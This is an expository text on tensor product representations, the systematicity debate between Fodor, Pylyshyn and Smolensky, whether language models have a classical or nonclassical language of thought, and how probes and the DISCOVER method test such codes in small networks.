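A network has no reason to lay out its numbers as a tidy table. The version of the TPR that McCoy and colleagues look for therefore has two more ingredients:

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The matrix *W* turns the cells of the table into new numbers, each a weighted sum of the old ones, and *b* adds a constant to each. Together they stretch, rotate and shift the set of codes. A person looking at the new numbers may no longer see the structure, but a network can easily undo the change.

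For instance, let *b* be zero, and let *W* replace the first and third cells with their sum and difference, and the second and fourth cells with theirs. *W* then maps the four possible sentences as follows.

| Sentence | Cells of the table, row by row | After mixing by *W* |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 2, 0, 0, 2 |
| dogs chase cats | 1, −1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0, −2 |
| cats chase cats | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
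| dogs chase dogs | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 2, −2, 0, 0 |

No single cell is enough to tell whether cats are the subject. Before mixing, the first cell counts how often cats occur in the sentence but doesn't give their role. The second cell is 1 when cats are only the subject, −1 when they are only the object, and 0 when they are both or neither. After mixing, the second number is the same for the first two sentences, and the fourth is the same for the last two. Yet a linear probe with a weight of ¼ on each of the four mixed numbers outputs exactly 1 when cats are the subject and 0 when dogs are.

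### Shorter codes of the same family

Tensor products are large. With 400-entry fillers and ten independent roles, the table needs 4,000 cells, which would fill the entire activation in many language models. Several other schemes, often grouped as vector symbolic architectures, avoid this by compressing the table.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from 1991, add up the cells along each diagonal, wrapping around at the edges. This makes the code for a pair the same length as the code for a word. In the two-by-two example, one number is the sum of the top left and bottom right cells, and the other is the sum of the remaining two. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (0, 2) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (2, 0). The compression can give different sentences the same code, and "cats chase cats" also becomes (2, 0). Such confusions become rare when the vectors are long and random.

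Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute scheme multiplies filler and role entry by entry, which is equivalent to keeping only the main diagonal of the table. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes combine strings of zeros and ones. According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major schemes are special cases of the formula with *W* and *b*, given suitable vectors. A network that fits the formula could therefore be using any of them. Since Kanerva's codes are binary, the formula does not require a graded code.

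### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks, to which Smolensky was replying, started from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. *Explainability Through Systematicity* separates this fact about people's abilities from the structure of the propositions, which are related whether or not anybody can think both. Fodor regarded the fact about abilities as contingent, and so as something a theory of the mind has to explain.

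Fodor and Pylyshyn posed what Russin and colleagues call a dilemma for their opponents. If a network has no constituents, each thought is a separate ability, and a network trained on "John loves Mary" might well fail on "Mary loves John". If the network does behave systematically, it must be implementing a classical symbol system, so it may show how a brain realises symbols but offers no new theory of thinking.

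The worked example shows how a network could be systematic. The four vectors that encode "cats chase dogs" are enough to encode "dogs chase cats", so a system that can encode one sentence this way can also encode the other. But the example doesn't explain why a network would build its codes this way. A network that gave each sentence its own entry could have an entry for one and not the other. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that showing a network can be systematic is not enough, because a good theory must explain why minds have to be systematic.

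Robert Hadley replied in 1997 that this requirement is too strong, since a programmer could also write an unsystematic program for a classical machine. That seems right. Neither architecture guarantees systematic thought, so both sides must also explain how the system came to be organised.

Training doesn't always produce the symmetry in artificial networks. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, who trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. When *hedgehog* appeared only as a subject in the training data, the networks often made mistakes on sentences where it was an object. Possibly a network develops structured codes only for the combinations it was trained on. A TPR might then fit sentences with those combinations well but give no guidance about others.

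In 1993 David Chalmers objected to the first half of the dilemma. Everyone in the dispute agrees that a neural network can implement a classical symbol system. But such a network shares the basic features that supposedly prevent networks from being systematic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no reason to exempt it. Their argument therefore proves too much, as Russin and colleagues put it, because it would show that even classical systems are unsystematic when a network implements them. The worked example illustrates the same point on a small scale, since it uses only multiplication and addition.

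### Can a part that is nowhere in particular do anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin also had a more serious objection to Smolensky. Fodor required the parts of a representation to be present, or tokened, whenever the whole is. They argued that a TPR does not meet this requirement, and that something absent can't cause anything. On their view, even if a theorist can calculate that *cats* is the subject, *cats* plays no part in producing the network's behaviour.

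The example partly supports the claim about absence. The code for "cats chase dogs" has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the vector for *cats*, (1, 0), is neither a row nor a column of it. The four numbers also don't determine which parts went into them, because a filler (1, 1) in a role (1, 0) plus a filler (1, −1) in a role (0, 1) gives the same table.

The claim about causes is weaker, because what the rest of the network does can favour one way of dividing the table. Suppose a later layer multiplies each row by (½, ½). The layer still recovers *cats* if *squirrels* replaces *dogs* as the object, but recovers *squirrels* if it replaces *cats* as the subject. An experimenter could also subtract the table for *cats* as subject and add the one for *dogs* as subject, which changes the rows to (0, 0) and (2, 0), the code for "dogs chase dogs". If the network then behaved as it does when given that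 sentence, this would be good evidence that the subject affected its behaviour.

Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that the four numbers alone caused the result. In a computer each symbol has its own voltages, whereas here the subject and object share the same cells. But it's not clear why causes should have to occupy separate places. A note in a chord has an effect even though no separate portion of the air carries it. At any moment the air pressure at one point is a single quantity to which every note contributes, yet a nearby tuning fork will hum if its note is in the chord and stay nearly silent if it isn't.

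Fodor and Pylyshyn's original article leaves some room for this. In a passage that Piccinini quotes, they say that classical symbol structures correspond to real physical structures in the brain, and that relations among the brain's physical properties correspond to the way symbols combine. A TPR has such relations. Changing the subject from *dogs* to *cats* always adds the same table, with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whether the object is *cats* or *dogs*.

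The objection does succeed against a network in which nothing responds to the roles. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) similarly find it unclear what use a language of thought would be if no computation operated over it. They also describe a mind that has fully structured thoughts but moves between them by association alone, so that *Paris* brings up *France* and the structure of the thoughts has no effect. The structure of a TPR could likewise have no effect on what the network does.

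### Getting the parts back, or working without them

In 1990, Tim van Gelder helped Smolensky's side by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality. A written sentence is compositional by concatenation, because it physically contains its words. A code is functionally compositional if general and reliable procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole, even if the whole does not physically contain them.

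Numbers can serve as a functionally compositional code, as Kurt Gödel showed for formulas of logic. If *cats* is 1 and *dogs* is 2, we can encode a sentence by raising 2 to the power of the subject and 3 to the power of the object, then multiplying the results. "Cats chase dogs" is then 2¹ × 3² = 18, and "dogs chase cats" is 2² × 3¹ = 12. Factorising 18 recovers both words, although the number itself contains no symbol for either. TPRs are also functionally compositional, because the tensor product and addition build them and unbinding recovers their parts. Fodor and McLaughlin require the parts to be present in the whole, as they are in a concatenated sentence, but van Gelder's distinction shows that this is an extra assumption about thought.

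However, functional compositionality is easy to achieve. The number 18 is useless to a system that can't factorise it, just as a TPR is useless to a network that can't unbind it or otherwise use its roles. The definition is relevant to how a network thinks only if it concerns procedures the network itself can carry out, not just those available to a researcher with a probe.

The network may not need to recover the parts. In an experiment published in 1990, Chalmers trained one network, of a type designed by Jordan Pollack, to compress short sentences into vectors and expand them again. He trained a second network to turn the vector for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", into the vector for its passive, "Michael is loved by John". The second network did this without extracting the words. It also succeeded with sentences that Chalmers had kept out of its training, so it had not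 just memorised pairs of vectors.

In the worked example, reversing the sign of every number in the right-hand column is an operation of this kind. It turns the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, −1) and (1, 1), so "cats chase dogs" becomes "dogs chase cats". It works because it turns the subject vector into the object vector and vice versa, so it would swap the subject and object of any sentence in this code. The vectors for *cats* and *dogs* do not appear at any step.

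The classical procedure would find the subject, find the object and write each in the other's place. The sign reversal has no steps that correspond to finding or writing either word, so by Chalmers's test for implementation, it does not implement that procedure.

### Representing a structure and having one

Even if a vector can have sentence-like structure, language models might not need it. Gottlieb and colleagues report the philosopher Colin Klein's argument that language models represent structure but probably don't use structured representations. They add that if Klein is right, language models have no language of thought. On one influential theory, the models would also be unable to make inferences, because an inference has to follow a rule that applies to a thought because of the thought's constituents. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon say Klein concludes that a model's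 own formats are remarkably simple compared with ours.

The distinction between describing a structure and having that structure is familiar. The words "a trunk with two branches" describe something that forks, but the words stand in a row. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, explains the distinction in terms of computer science. A format consists of the operations it allows and the properties those operations preserve. A list has an order, so a program can sort it, but sorting a set makes no sense. A program can also store a graph, a network of points joined by lines, so that adding a line automatically adds any missing points at its ends. A picture of the graph may contain the same information, but adding a line to the picture does not automatically add the missing points.

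Klein then asks which formats a transformer allows, distinguishing those with no order, those with a single order, like lists, and those with more structure, like trees. Klein takes it as established that human language processing requires the last kind, and argues that transformers support at most a single order. The paper is a draft, and Klein was not entirely happy with it when putting it online, but stood by the general argument.

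In some transformers, every position takes in information from every other. Shuffling the input vectors of such a model produces the same outputs, shuffled in the same way. Without information about position, a model that continued "cats eat fish and" with "rats" would also continue "fish eat cats and" with "rats". Klein compares the collection of vectors to a bag of Scrabble tiles. Real models distinguish different word orders by adding information about position to the vectors or using it in the attention step. According to Klein, this lets the model represent the order, but the collection itself remains unordered.

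In most models that generate text, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. This gives the positions an order, but it also prevents later words from changing the vectors at earlier positions. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". *Fish* is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but the vector at *fish* has to be the same in both. Klein concludes that a model of this kind can't easily build a tree, because building one often requires attaching later words to earlier ones.

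Klein admits that the model could get around this if each later position carried the whole structure up to that point. But the model applies the same operations at every position, so every position would have to be able to hold structures of any complexity, and Klein sees no obvious mechanism for that.

This is the weak point of the argument, because a TPR holds a structure inside a single vector. Klein's results concern how the vectors at different positions relate, and we can infer little from them about how the numbers within one vector relate. The vector at the last word could contain the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) even if the vectors as a group were as disorderly as Scrabble tiles. It could also record that *fish* was a verb, although the vector at *fish* could not. McCoy and colleagues similarly propose that the vector at each token encodes that token and the ones before it as a set of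 filler–role pairs. They test this with DISCOVER, a method that fits a TPR to a network's activations.

Klein is right that no vector of fixed length can exactly encode structures of unlimited size, but that is a weaker conclusion, and it applies to people too. Most readers lose track of "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked", but this doesn't show that they understand shorter sentences without using any structure.

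If Klein is right that a format depends on its operations, a vector that happens to match a TPR is not yet a structured representation. The model must also operate on the vector in ways that depend on the roles and work for different fillers, like the sign reversal in the example. Whether it does so may differ from one part of a model to another. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that language models contain several kinds of representation. Some are labels with no meaningful resemblance to what they stand for, while in others the relations between the representations correspond to relations between the things represented.

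### Three views of symbols in networks

McCoy and colleagues set out three positions on how neural networks relate to symbol systems. Eliminativists hold that the success of networks allows cognitive science to do without symbols. For them, a symbolic theory is at best a rough description of what a network does, and often a misleading one. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. Smolensky compared symbolic theories of the mind with Newton's physics, which closely approximates quantum mechanics for large objects but breaks down for small ones.

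Suppose a trained network encodes "cats chase dogs" with rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.95, −1.05), slightly off the exact TPR. Unbinding the subject gives (1, −0.05), which is very close to *cats*. An implementationalist would treat the difference as noise in the hardware. An eliminativist would say that the network's behaviour depends on the four numbers themselves, and that *cats* and *subject* are only convenient names for a pattern in them. A limitivist would say that the TPR explains why the network gets the subject right, but that the small departures from it may affect other things the network does; for instance, they might encode that cats rarely chase dogs.

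McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, mainly because the TPRs they fitted to language models worked well but not perfectly. They think the departures from a perfect fit could be noise, but suspect that some help networks combine rule-like processing with the fuzzier, statistical side of language. They leave open which limit is involved. It might be the limit of more training, larger networks, more precise numbers or less noise.

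This openness makes limitivism hard to refute. Almost any system approximates some symbol system to some degree, and an imperfect fit may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong roles. The view becomes testable when someone specifies the symbol system, measures how far the network departs from it, and shows that the departures matter.

Nonclassical LOT is closest to limitivism. It is not eliminativist, because it keeps sentence-like parts, and it does not fit implementationalism if the symbol system to be implemented is digital. Piccinini holds that the computations that process thought rely on syntactic structure and many other features, which is similar to what McCoy and colleagues suspect about departures from a TPR. But limitivists judge a network against an exact symbol system, and Nonclassical LOT does not require that standard.

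A code can be both exact and nondigital. Smolensky and colleagues have developed systems in which a role can hold a weighted blend of fillers. In the worked example, a subject that is 0.7 *cats* and 0.3 *dogs*, with *dogs* as the object, gives rows (0.7, 0.7) and (1.3, −0.7). Unbinding the subject role returns exactly (0.7, 0.3). The sentence has a definite subject role, but its filler can vary by degrees, which a string of words from a fixed stock could not allow.

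If later layers treated anything near (1, 0) as exactly *cats* and anything near (0, 1) as exactly *dogs*, and the roles had a definite order, the tensor product representation (TPR) would be the vehicle of a Classical language of thought. Finding that a network uses a TPR would therefore support the claim that it has sentence-like representations, but it would not settle whether they are digital.

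## What a nondigital code predicts for probes

Fitting a tensor product representation (TPR) to a language model doesn't show whether the model's code is digital, but other measurements might help determine this. Piccinini doesn't predict their results, so the predictions in the table are inferred from his definitions.

The table compares three idealised codes. In a digital language-like code, each word corresponds to a cluster of states, later layers treat all states in a cluster alike, and the words have a definite order. In a nondigital language-like code, the parts still serve as subject and predicate, but they vary by degrees and later layers use that variation. A code with no language-like structure might give every sentence its own entry, like the hundred-entry network for Evans's toy language, or only add up word vectors.

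| Question | Digital, language-like | Nondigital, language-like | Not language-like | Most telling result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe recover the parts? | Yes, even in new combinations | Yes, even in new combinations | Perhaps the words, but roles only in familiar sentences | Success on new combinations, which counts against a code without sentence-like parts |
| Does a part keep the same vector in every context? | Yes, apart from variation that has no effect | Roughly, and the variation can matter | There may be no vector for the part | Whether behaviour changes when someone erases the variation |
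| Does swapping one part for another work? | Exactly, for every word | Approximately, and better for some words than others | Not for new combinations | Whether the failures depend on meaning |
| Do small changes have graded effects? | No effect up to a boundary, then a jump | Yes | Either is possible | The response of later layers, one sentence at a time |
| Does processing respond to content as well as form? | Only if the rules mention content | Yes | To content, without regard to structure | How the same operation fares on likely and unlikely sentences |
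| Is the structure in one place? | Either is possible | Probably spread out | Either is possible | None |

### The same word in different contexts

At a meeting in 1984, Pylyshyn suggested finding the part of a network's state that stands for coffee by subtracting the state for a cup without coffee from the state for a cup with coffee. Smolensky worked through the suggestion with an imaginary network whose units stand for simple features. The state for a cup with coffee includes an upright container with a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt smell, a brown liquid with a flat top and curved sides, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the state for the empty cup removes the container and leaves the rest.

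In Smolensky's example, subtracting the vector for an empty cup from the vector for a cup of coffee leaves a vector that represents coffee as it is in a cup. It includes contact with porcelain, which coffee in a can lacks, and a flat top, which coffee spilled on a man lacks. Subtractions in other contexts give different vectors for coffee, which share a family resemblance. In a symbol system, a symbol's context consists of the other symbols around it, but in Smolensky's network the context also changes the symbol's internal structure.

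In an exact TPR, by contrast, a given swap adds the same vector in every context. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the example of lists of numbers, where the code for 2, 5, 7 minus the code for 2, 1, 7 equals the code for 3, 5, 0 minus the code for 3, 1, 0. Both differences are "5 in second place" minus "1 in second place", because everything else cancels.

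Nonclassical LOT permits either result, since a graded code can have fixed word vectors. Variation would not refute Classical LOT, because it may be irrelevant to what the code represents, just as differences in how people write the letter *a* are irrelevant to someone reading for the words. When Zhang and McCoy compared sentences that differed only in their subject, the differences between one model's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. The shortfall could be context of the kind Smolensky described, or noise.

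To test whether later layers use the contextual part of the vectors for coffee, a researcher could average those vectors over many contexts and replace each one with the average. If later layers treat coffee as a digital symbol, this should change nothing. If they use the contextual part, the network should lose specific information, such as the fact that the coffee is touching porcelain. The result would be hard to interpret if the network also stored that information somewhere else.

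### Swaps and small changes

If an experimenter changes 407 to 507, no trace of the 4 remains, and whatever reads the number afterwards behaves as if it had always been 507. In a graded code, the representations of the verb and object may carry traces of the old subject, so replacing *cats* with *dogs* may only partly succeed.

Approximate success is weak evidence for a graded code, because an experimenter who has slightly misidentified a digital code will also get approximate results. McCoy and colleagues changed one language model's behaviour as intended in about nine edits out of ten, and either a graded code or a slightly misidentified digital one could explain the failures. The pattern of failures is more informative. If replacing *cats* with *dogs* works better than replacing *cats* with *teapots*, and the experimenter has estimated all three vectors equally well, the code probably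 mixes the subject's identity with what subjects of that kind usually do.

Small changes provide a more direct test. Suppose *cats* is (1, 0) and *dogs* is (0, 1), and an experimenter moves the subject a tenth of the way from *cats* to *dogs*, to (0.9, 0.1). A network with a digital code would restore this to (1, 0), or behave as if it had, and would do the same for larger changes up to some boundary, perhaps at (0.5, 0.5). In a network with a graded code, the 0.1 would have an effect, perhaps by making "barked" slightly more likely as a later word.

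The choice of measurement can make a smooth change look abrupt or an abrupt change look smooth. A language model's most probable next word changes abruptly even if the activations and probabilities that determine it change smoothly, so the experimenter should look at the probabilities or at the activations in later layers. Averaging over sentences can hide a jump. If the responses to ten sentences each jump at a different one of ten evenly spaced points, their average rises in ten small steps and looks almost smooth.

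### Form, content and location

The sign reversal in the earlier worked example operates on vectors but depends only on form. Piccinini expects thought processing to depend on much more than form. A network that processed thoughts this way might turn "dogs chase cats" into the passive more reliably than "cats chase dogs", because dogs more often do the chasing.

This would still not rule out a digital code. Piccinini discusses the probabilistic language of thought, a family of models by Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues in which concepts resemble functions in a programming language and the programs calculate with probabilities. Such a program could store the probability that a dog chases a cat and use it whenever it processed a sentence about that. It would respond to content, and even have degrees of belief, while storing every number in digits. Evidence that a model represents something *as*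 a matter of degree therefore does not by itself show that its code varies by degrees.

Location is even less informative. Finding the subject spread over thousands of numbers would not show that the code is nondigital, because Kanerva's binary codes are spread out too. A graded quantity can also sit in one place, like the height of mercury in a thermometer. In the model that McCoy and colleagues edited, the identity of a word was fairly local to its own token, while information about its role was spread over many tokens. An experimenter can use this to decide where to make an edit, but not to determine whether the code is digital.

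### Why successful decoding does not decide between the two views

Zhang and McCoy show that a linear probe can do the same job as unbinding. They build a probe from a fitted TPR. The probe undoes the mixing matrix *W* and the constant *b*, unbinds one role, and compares the resulting vector with each vocabulary word's vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single set of weights. The constructed probes were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way.

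The probe's calculation is the same whether the word vectors are digital or graded. If the subject is exactly *cats*, the probe returns *cats* in both cases. The two codes differ in how later layers would treat a subject slightly different from *cats*, which the probe does not measure.

A probe's failure is also inconclusive. In some of the small recurrent networks that Zhang and McCoy studied, linear probes could not fully recover the items in a list. Yet a tensor product representation fitted to the same networks could replace their encodings with almost no loss of accuracy, so the structure was present in a form the probes could not fully decode.

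A test based on Fodor's work has the same limitation. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who infers "turtles are slower than Ferraris" from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" must treat the two occurrences of *rabbits* as the same, not merely similar. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned this into a requirement that some procedure map a network's internal states to discrete labels in the same way for every occurrence of a concept. They used linear classifiers for this mapping and counted them as part of the system under test.

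The image-recognition networks that Lovering and Pavlick examined met the sameness requirement, but the sameness might have come from the probing classifier, whose labels are discrete by design. Lovering and Pavlick would probably not mind, since they think the question is what a system does and why, not whether it stores vectors or symbols. The networks failed a further test, because removing a concept from their internal state did not change their answers in the expected way. The concepts tested were unordered combinations, such as a ring of ovals with fuzzy edges, so the tests do not cover the difference between a subject and an object.

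Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of "classical". Fodor and Pylyshyn defined the classical position as a commitment to representations with combinatorial syntactic and semantic structure, without mentioning digits. In *Language of Thought*, Aydede says the central claim of Smolensky and like-minded researchers is that neural networks can have a combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it. A probe that found such structure would support the classical side under Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, but under Piccinini's it would support Computational LOT at most, and only with evidence that the network processes the structure.

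### What would count against the nonclassical view

The claim that language models have a nonclassical language of thought could fail in two ways. One is that the models use digits. To show this, a researcher would have to find that the activations for words fall into a limited number of clusters, that differences within a cluster have no effect on later layers, and that the clusters occur in a definite order the network uses.

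Alternatively, the models might lack sentence-like parts, or have them without using them. Evidence for either would include probes that fail on new combinations of words and roles, swaps that work only for sentences the model has often seen, and edits to a supposed subject that leave the model's answers unchanged. Even if these tests succeeded, finding that a model ties *Greg* to *Italy* would not establish that it has a subject and a predicate.

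Researchers also need to state their predictions before running the experiment. If a defender of the nonclassical view takes every imperfect swap as evidence of a graded code, and every perfect swap as evidence of a graded code that happens to be exact, no experiment could count against the view.

### Misreading a probe for one role

Probe scores are easy to misinterpret even when the code is known exactly. In the earlier worked example, "cats chase dogs" has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), while "dogs chase cats" has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1).

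A probe for cats as subject has a weight of ½ on each number in the top row and ignores the bottom row. It scores ½ + ½ = 1 on "cats chase dogs" and ½ − ½ = 0 on "dogs chase cats". A researcher who labelled it the "cats" probe might conclude that the model did not represent cats in the second sentence, or had no stable representation of cats.

Both conclusions would be wrong. A probe for cats as object has weights of ½ and −½ on the top row, so it scores 0 on the first sentence and 1 on the second. Adding the two probes' weights gives 1 and 0, a probe for cats in either role that scores 1 on both sentences. The two original probes test for the same *cats* vector, (1, 0), after unbinding different roles. Zhang and McCoy's constructed probes for subjects and objects also share their word vectors.

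The mistake is most likely when cats are always the subject in the positive training examples. Training then does not teach the probe to distinguish "cats" from "cats as subject", and the researcher will not notice until somebody tests the probe on a sentence in which a dog chases a cat.

### Misreading overlap as doubt

Another mistake arises when role vectors overlap. Let *cats* again be (1, 0) and *dogs* (0, 1), but let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0.6, 0.8). "Cats chase dogs" now has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

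An obvious way to read the subject is to project onto the subject's own vector, which means multiplying each row by (1, 0) and adding up. The top row gives 1 and the bottom row gives 0.6, so the result is *cats* plus 0.6 *dogs*. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model is 60% confident that dogs are doing the chasing.

The 0.6 is the overlap between the two role vectors, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8, not a measure of confidence, and it would appear in every sentence. If the object were *squirrels*, the result would be *cats* plus 0.6 *squirrels*. The correct unbinding vector is (1, −0.75), which gives 1 with the subject role and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the object role. Applying it to the two rows gives 1 and 0, which is *cats* alone.

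A real blend, like the earlier subject that was 0.7 *cats* and 0.3 *dogs*, would remain after correct unbinding, but even then it might not be a degree of belief. It could reflect an ambiguous word, or a cat that resembles a dog.

A probe trained on sentences in which subjects and objects vary independently can learn to correct for the overlap. The error is more likely if a researcher averages the activations for each of two groups of sentences, uses the difference as a direction, and projects new activations onto it.

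### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Reading a degree of belief would require identifying the system's attitude to a proposition, as well as finding the right words in the right roles. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding the concepts a system uses from finding its propositional attitudes, such as believing something, wanting it, or supposing it for the sake of argument. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the whole proposition doesn't settle the attitude. A system that represents a certain group as often being denied loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

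Recovering roles and fillers helps in getting from concepts to propositions but does not identify the propositional attitude, such as belief. A language model that has just processed "cats chase dogs" in a story may encode the complete sentence in its activations without treating it as true.

Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a second system would list an AI system's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning and judges, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to a certain square. It then adopts that move as a goal and makes it. The move appears in the log as the condition of a judgement, as a goal and as an action, and a probe for the move alone might respond the same way to all three. The 0.8 also applies to the whole conditional judgement, unlike the 0.6 in the misread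 sentence, which was attached to a single word.

Probes are poorly suited to finding a model's goals. Training a probe requires examples with known answers, which researchers have for facts such as whether a square on a game board is occupied, but not for what a model wants. Chalmers notes that theories of mental content usually appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses that state, or both. Probes measure information, but desire depends mostly on use, since a system wants an outcome, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

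A log based on activations would also be incomplete. Activations can hold a judgement the model is making now, but its inactive belief that Paris is the capital of France would be in its weights. Some contents may also depend on the world outside the system. In Hilary Putnam's example, two people in identical internal states mean different things by "water" because different liquids fill the lakes where they live.

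Chalmers extends the notion of an attitude to cover a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings, and even a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. A system can have attitudes in this sense without a language of thought, so a researcher could find out what it represents and aims at without finding a subject or predicate inside it.

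## Experiments on small networks with known tasks

When a probe finds no subject in a language model's activations, either the probe missed it or the model never represented it. Training a small network on one simple task removes this uncertainty. A network that reverses the list Q M Z to give Z M Q must represent the letters and their order somewhere. Only the form of the code is unknown, and researchers can test a proposed form by forcing the network's activations into it and checking whether the answers are still right. They can also build a small network around a code they choose and see which methods give wrong results.

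### Rebuilding a list from letters and positions

McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to fit a TPR to a network's activations. Their main example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a single vector after each item. This network's encoder reads the list and ends with a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder receives only that vector and writes the list backwards. They trained ten copies from different random starting points. All ten reversed every list in a test set not used in training, so the 64 numbers must contain every letter and its place.

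DISCOVER has four steps.

1. The researcher decides what to count as fillers and roles. For Q M Z the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be *first*, *second* and *third*.
2. Each letter and each role gets a vector of 20 numbers. Multiplying and adding these as in any TPR gives a table of 400 cells for each list, which the matrix *W* and the constant *b* turn into 64 numbers.
3. A training procedure adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's own vectors.
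4. The researcher discards the encoder and gives the decoder the fitted vectors for new lists. The score is the share of lists that the decoder still gets entirely right.

DISCOVER has to reproduce the whole activation, or at least everything the decoder needs, whereas an ordinary probe extracts one property and can ignore the rest.

Choosing the roles is the hard part, because a letter's position can be described in many ways. McCoy and colleagues compared five schemes. The table shows the roles that each one assigns to the letters of Q M Z C.

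| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from the end | 3rd from the end | 2nd from the end | at the end |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
| Wickelroles (the letter's neighbours) | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

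With bidirectional roles, the decoder got at least 99.98% of the lists right in each of the ten copies. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well. Left-to-right roles and the bag-of-words scheme, which records the letters without their order, did poorly.

Left-to-right roles are a sensible way to encode a list, so their failure shows that DISCOVER does not get a good fit with every sensible set of roles. They impose a strict condition on the code: replacing Q with V at the front of a list must add the same vector to the encoding of Q S as to the encoding of Q M Z. The encoder's vectors evidently don't meet this condition. A letter's distance from the end is more useful for reversing a list, because it determines when the network must write that letter.

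### Other tasks and other designs

McCoy and colleagues then trained networks on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving it, which means taking letters alternately from the two ends, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. They used four designs: the recurrent network, a simple feedforward network that receives the whole list at once, a transformer, and a "bottleneck" transformer. They included the last because each letter in an ordinary transformer has its own vector, which may need to hold only that letter and its position. The bottleneck transformer's decoder receives only the vector at the first position. That vector must therefore hold the whole list, which it can do because information in the encoder flows in both directions. They trained ten networks for each combination of task and design and fitted five role schemes to each network, for a total of 600 fits.

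Bidirectional roles worked in every combination. The lowest average was 97.3%, for the bottleneck transformer on reversing, and the rest were above 99%. Left-to-right roles generally did better than right-to-left roles on copying and worse on reversing, and usually neither was enough for interleaving. The left-to-right and right-to-left schemes have six roles each and are equally flexible, so the differences between their scores are good evidence that the scores reflect the networks' codes.

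More roles did not guarantee a better fit either. Lists of up to six letters need 21 bidirectional roles but 729 Wickelroles, and Wickelroles fit worse every time. This may be partly because they give A A B A A A and A A A B A A the same code, but few lists are ambiguous like this.

The bag-of-words scheme failed on all three tasks, as expected, because each depends on order. The same scheme fitted at least reasonably well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. Bidirectional roles still fitted better for most network designs, so the networks had kept some information about order. No scheme fitted every sorting network closely, and the best one for the ordinary transformer reached only 87.1%. Perhaps these networks only approximate a TPR, or use roles that nobody tried.

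McCoy and colleagues also edited single parts of the vector to test whether they work separately. Successfully replacing the whole vector does not show this. They took the reversing network's vector for W X C, subtracted the fitted vector for C at its position, and added the one for D at the same position. The decoder should then write D X W. These edits almost always worked, across all three tasks and in every design that packs the list into one vector.

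### Shared parts or memorised pairs

A network could pass these tests without separate codes for letters and positions. It might have memorised one vector for *Q in first place* and an unrelated one for *Q in second place*. DISCOVER can reproduce such a code if its vectors are long enough. For example, each letter could have a vector that is all zeros except for a single 1, in an entry that no other letter uses, and each role could have a vector of the same kind. The table for any pair then has a single 1, in a cell that no other pair uses, and *W* can map that cell to any vector.

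To see whether this happens, McCoy and colleagues built two encoders whose codes they knew, an approach called white-box testing. One encoder computed a TPR from random letter and role vectors. The other assigned an unrelated random vector to each pair of letter and position, and added up the vectors for the pairs in the list. Neither encoder was trained, because training might have given the second one some shared structure. Transformer decoders learned to copy lists from both codes with more than 99% accuracy.

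DISCOVER fitted both encoders well on lists made of familiar pairs. McCoy and colleagues then left some pairs out of the fitting data, so that A never appeared in first place, B never appeared in second, and so on up to F in sixth. On lists containing the missing pairs, the fit to the TPR encoder still worked, but the fit to the other encoder failed completely. If the pairs share no parts, the vectors for A in all the other places give no information about the vector for A in first place.

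This is close to Evans's test, in which a speaker learns a name from one sentence and has to understand it in others, but here the learner is DISCOVER. The network had already been trained on pairs with A in first place, so the test concerns how the network arranges pairs from its training. It doesn't show whether the network could handle a new pair.

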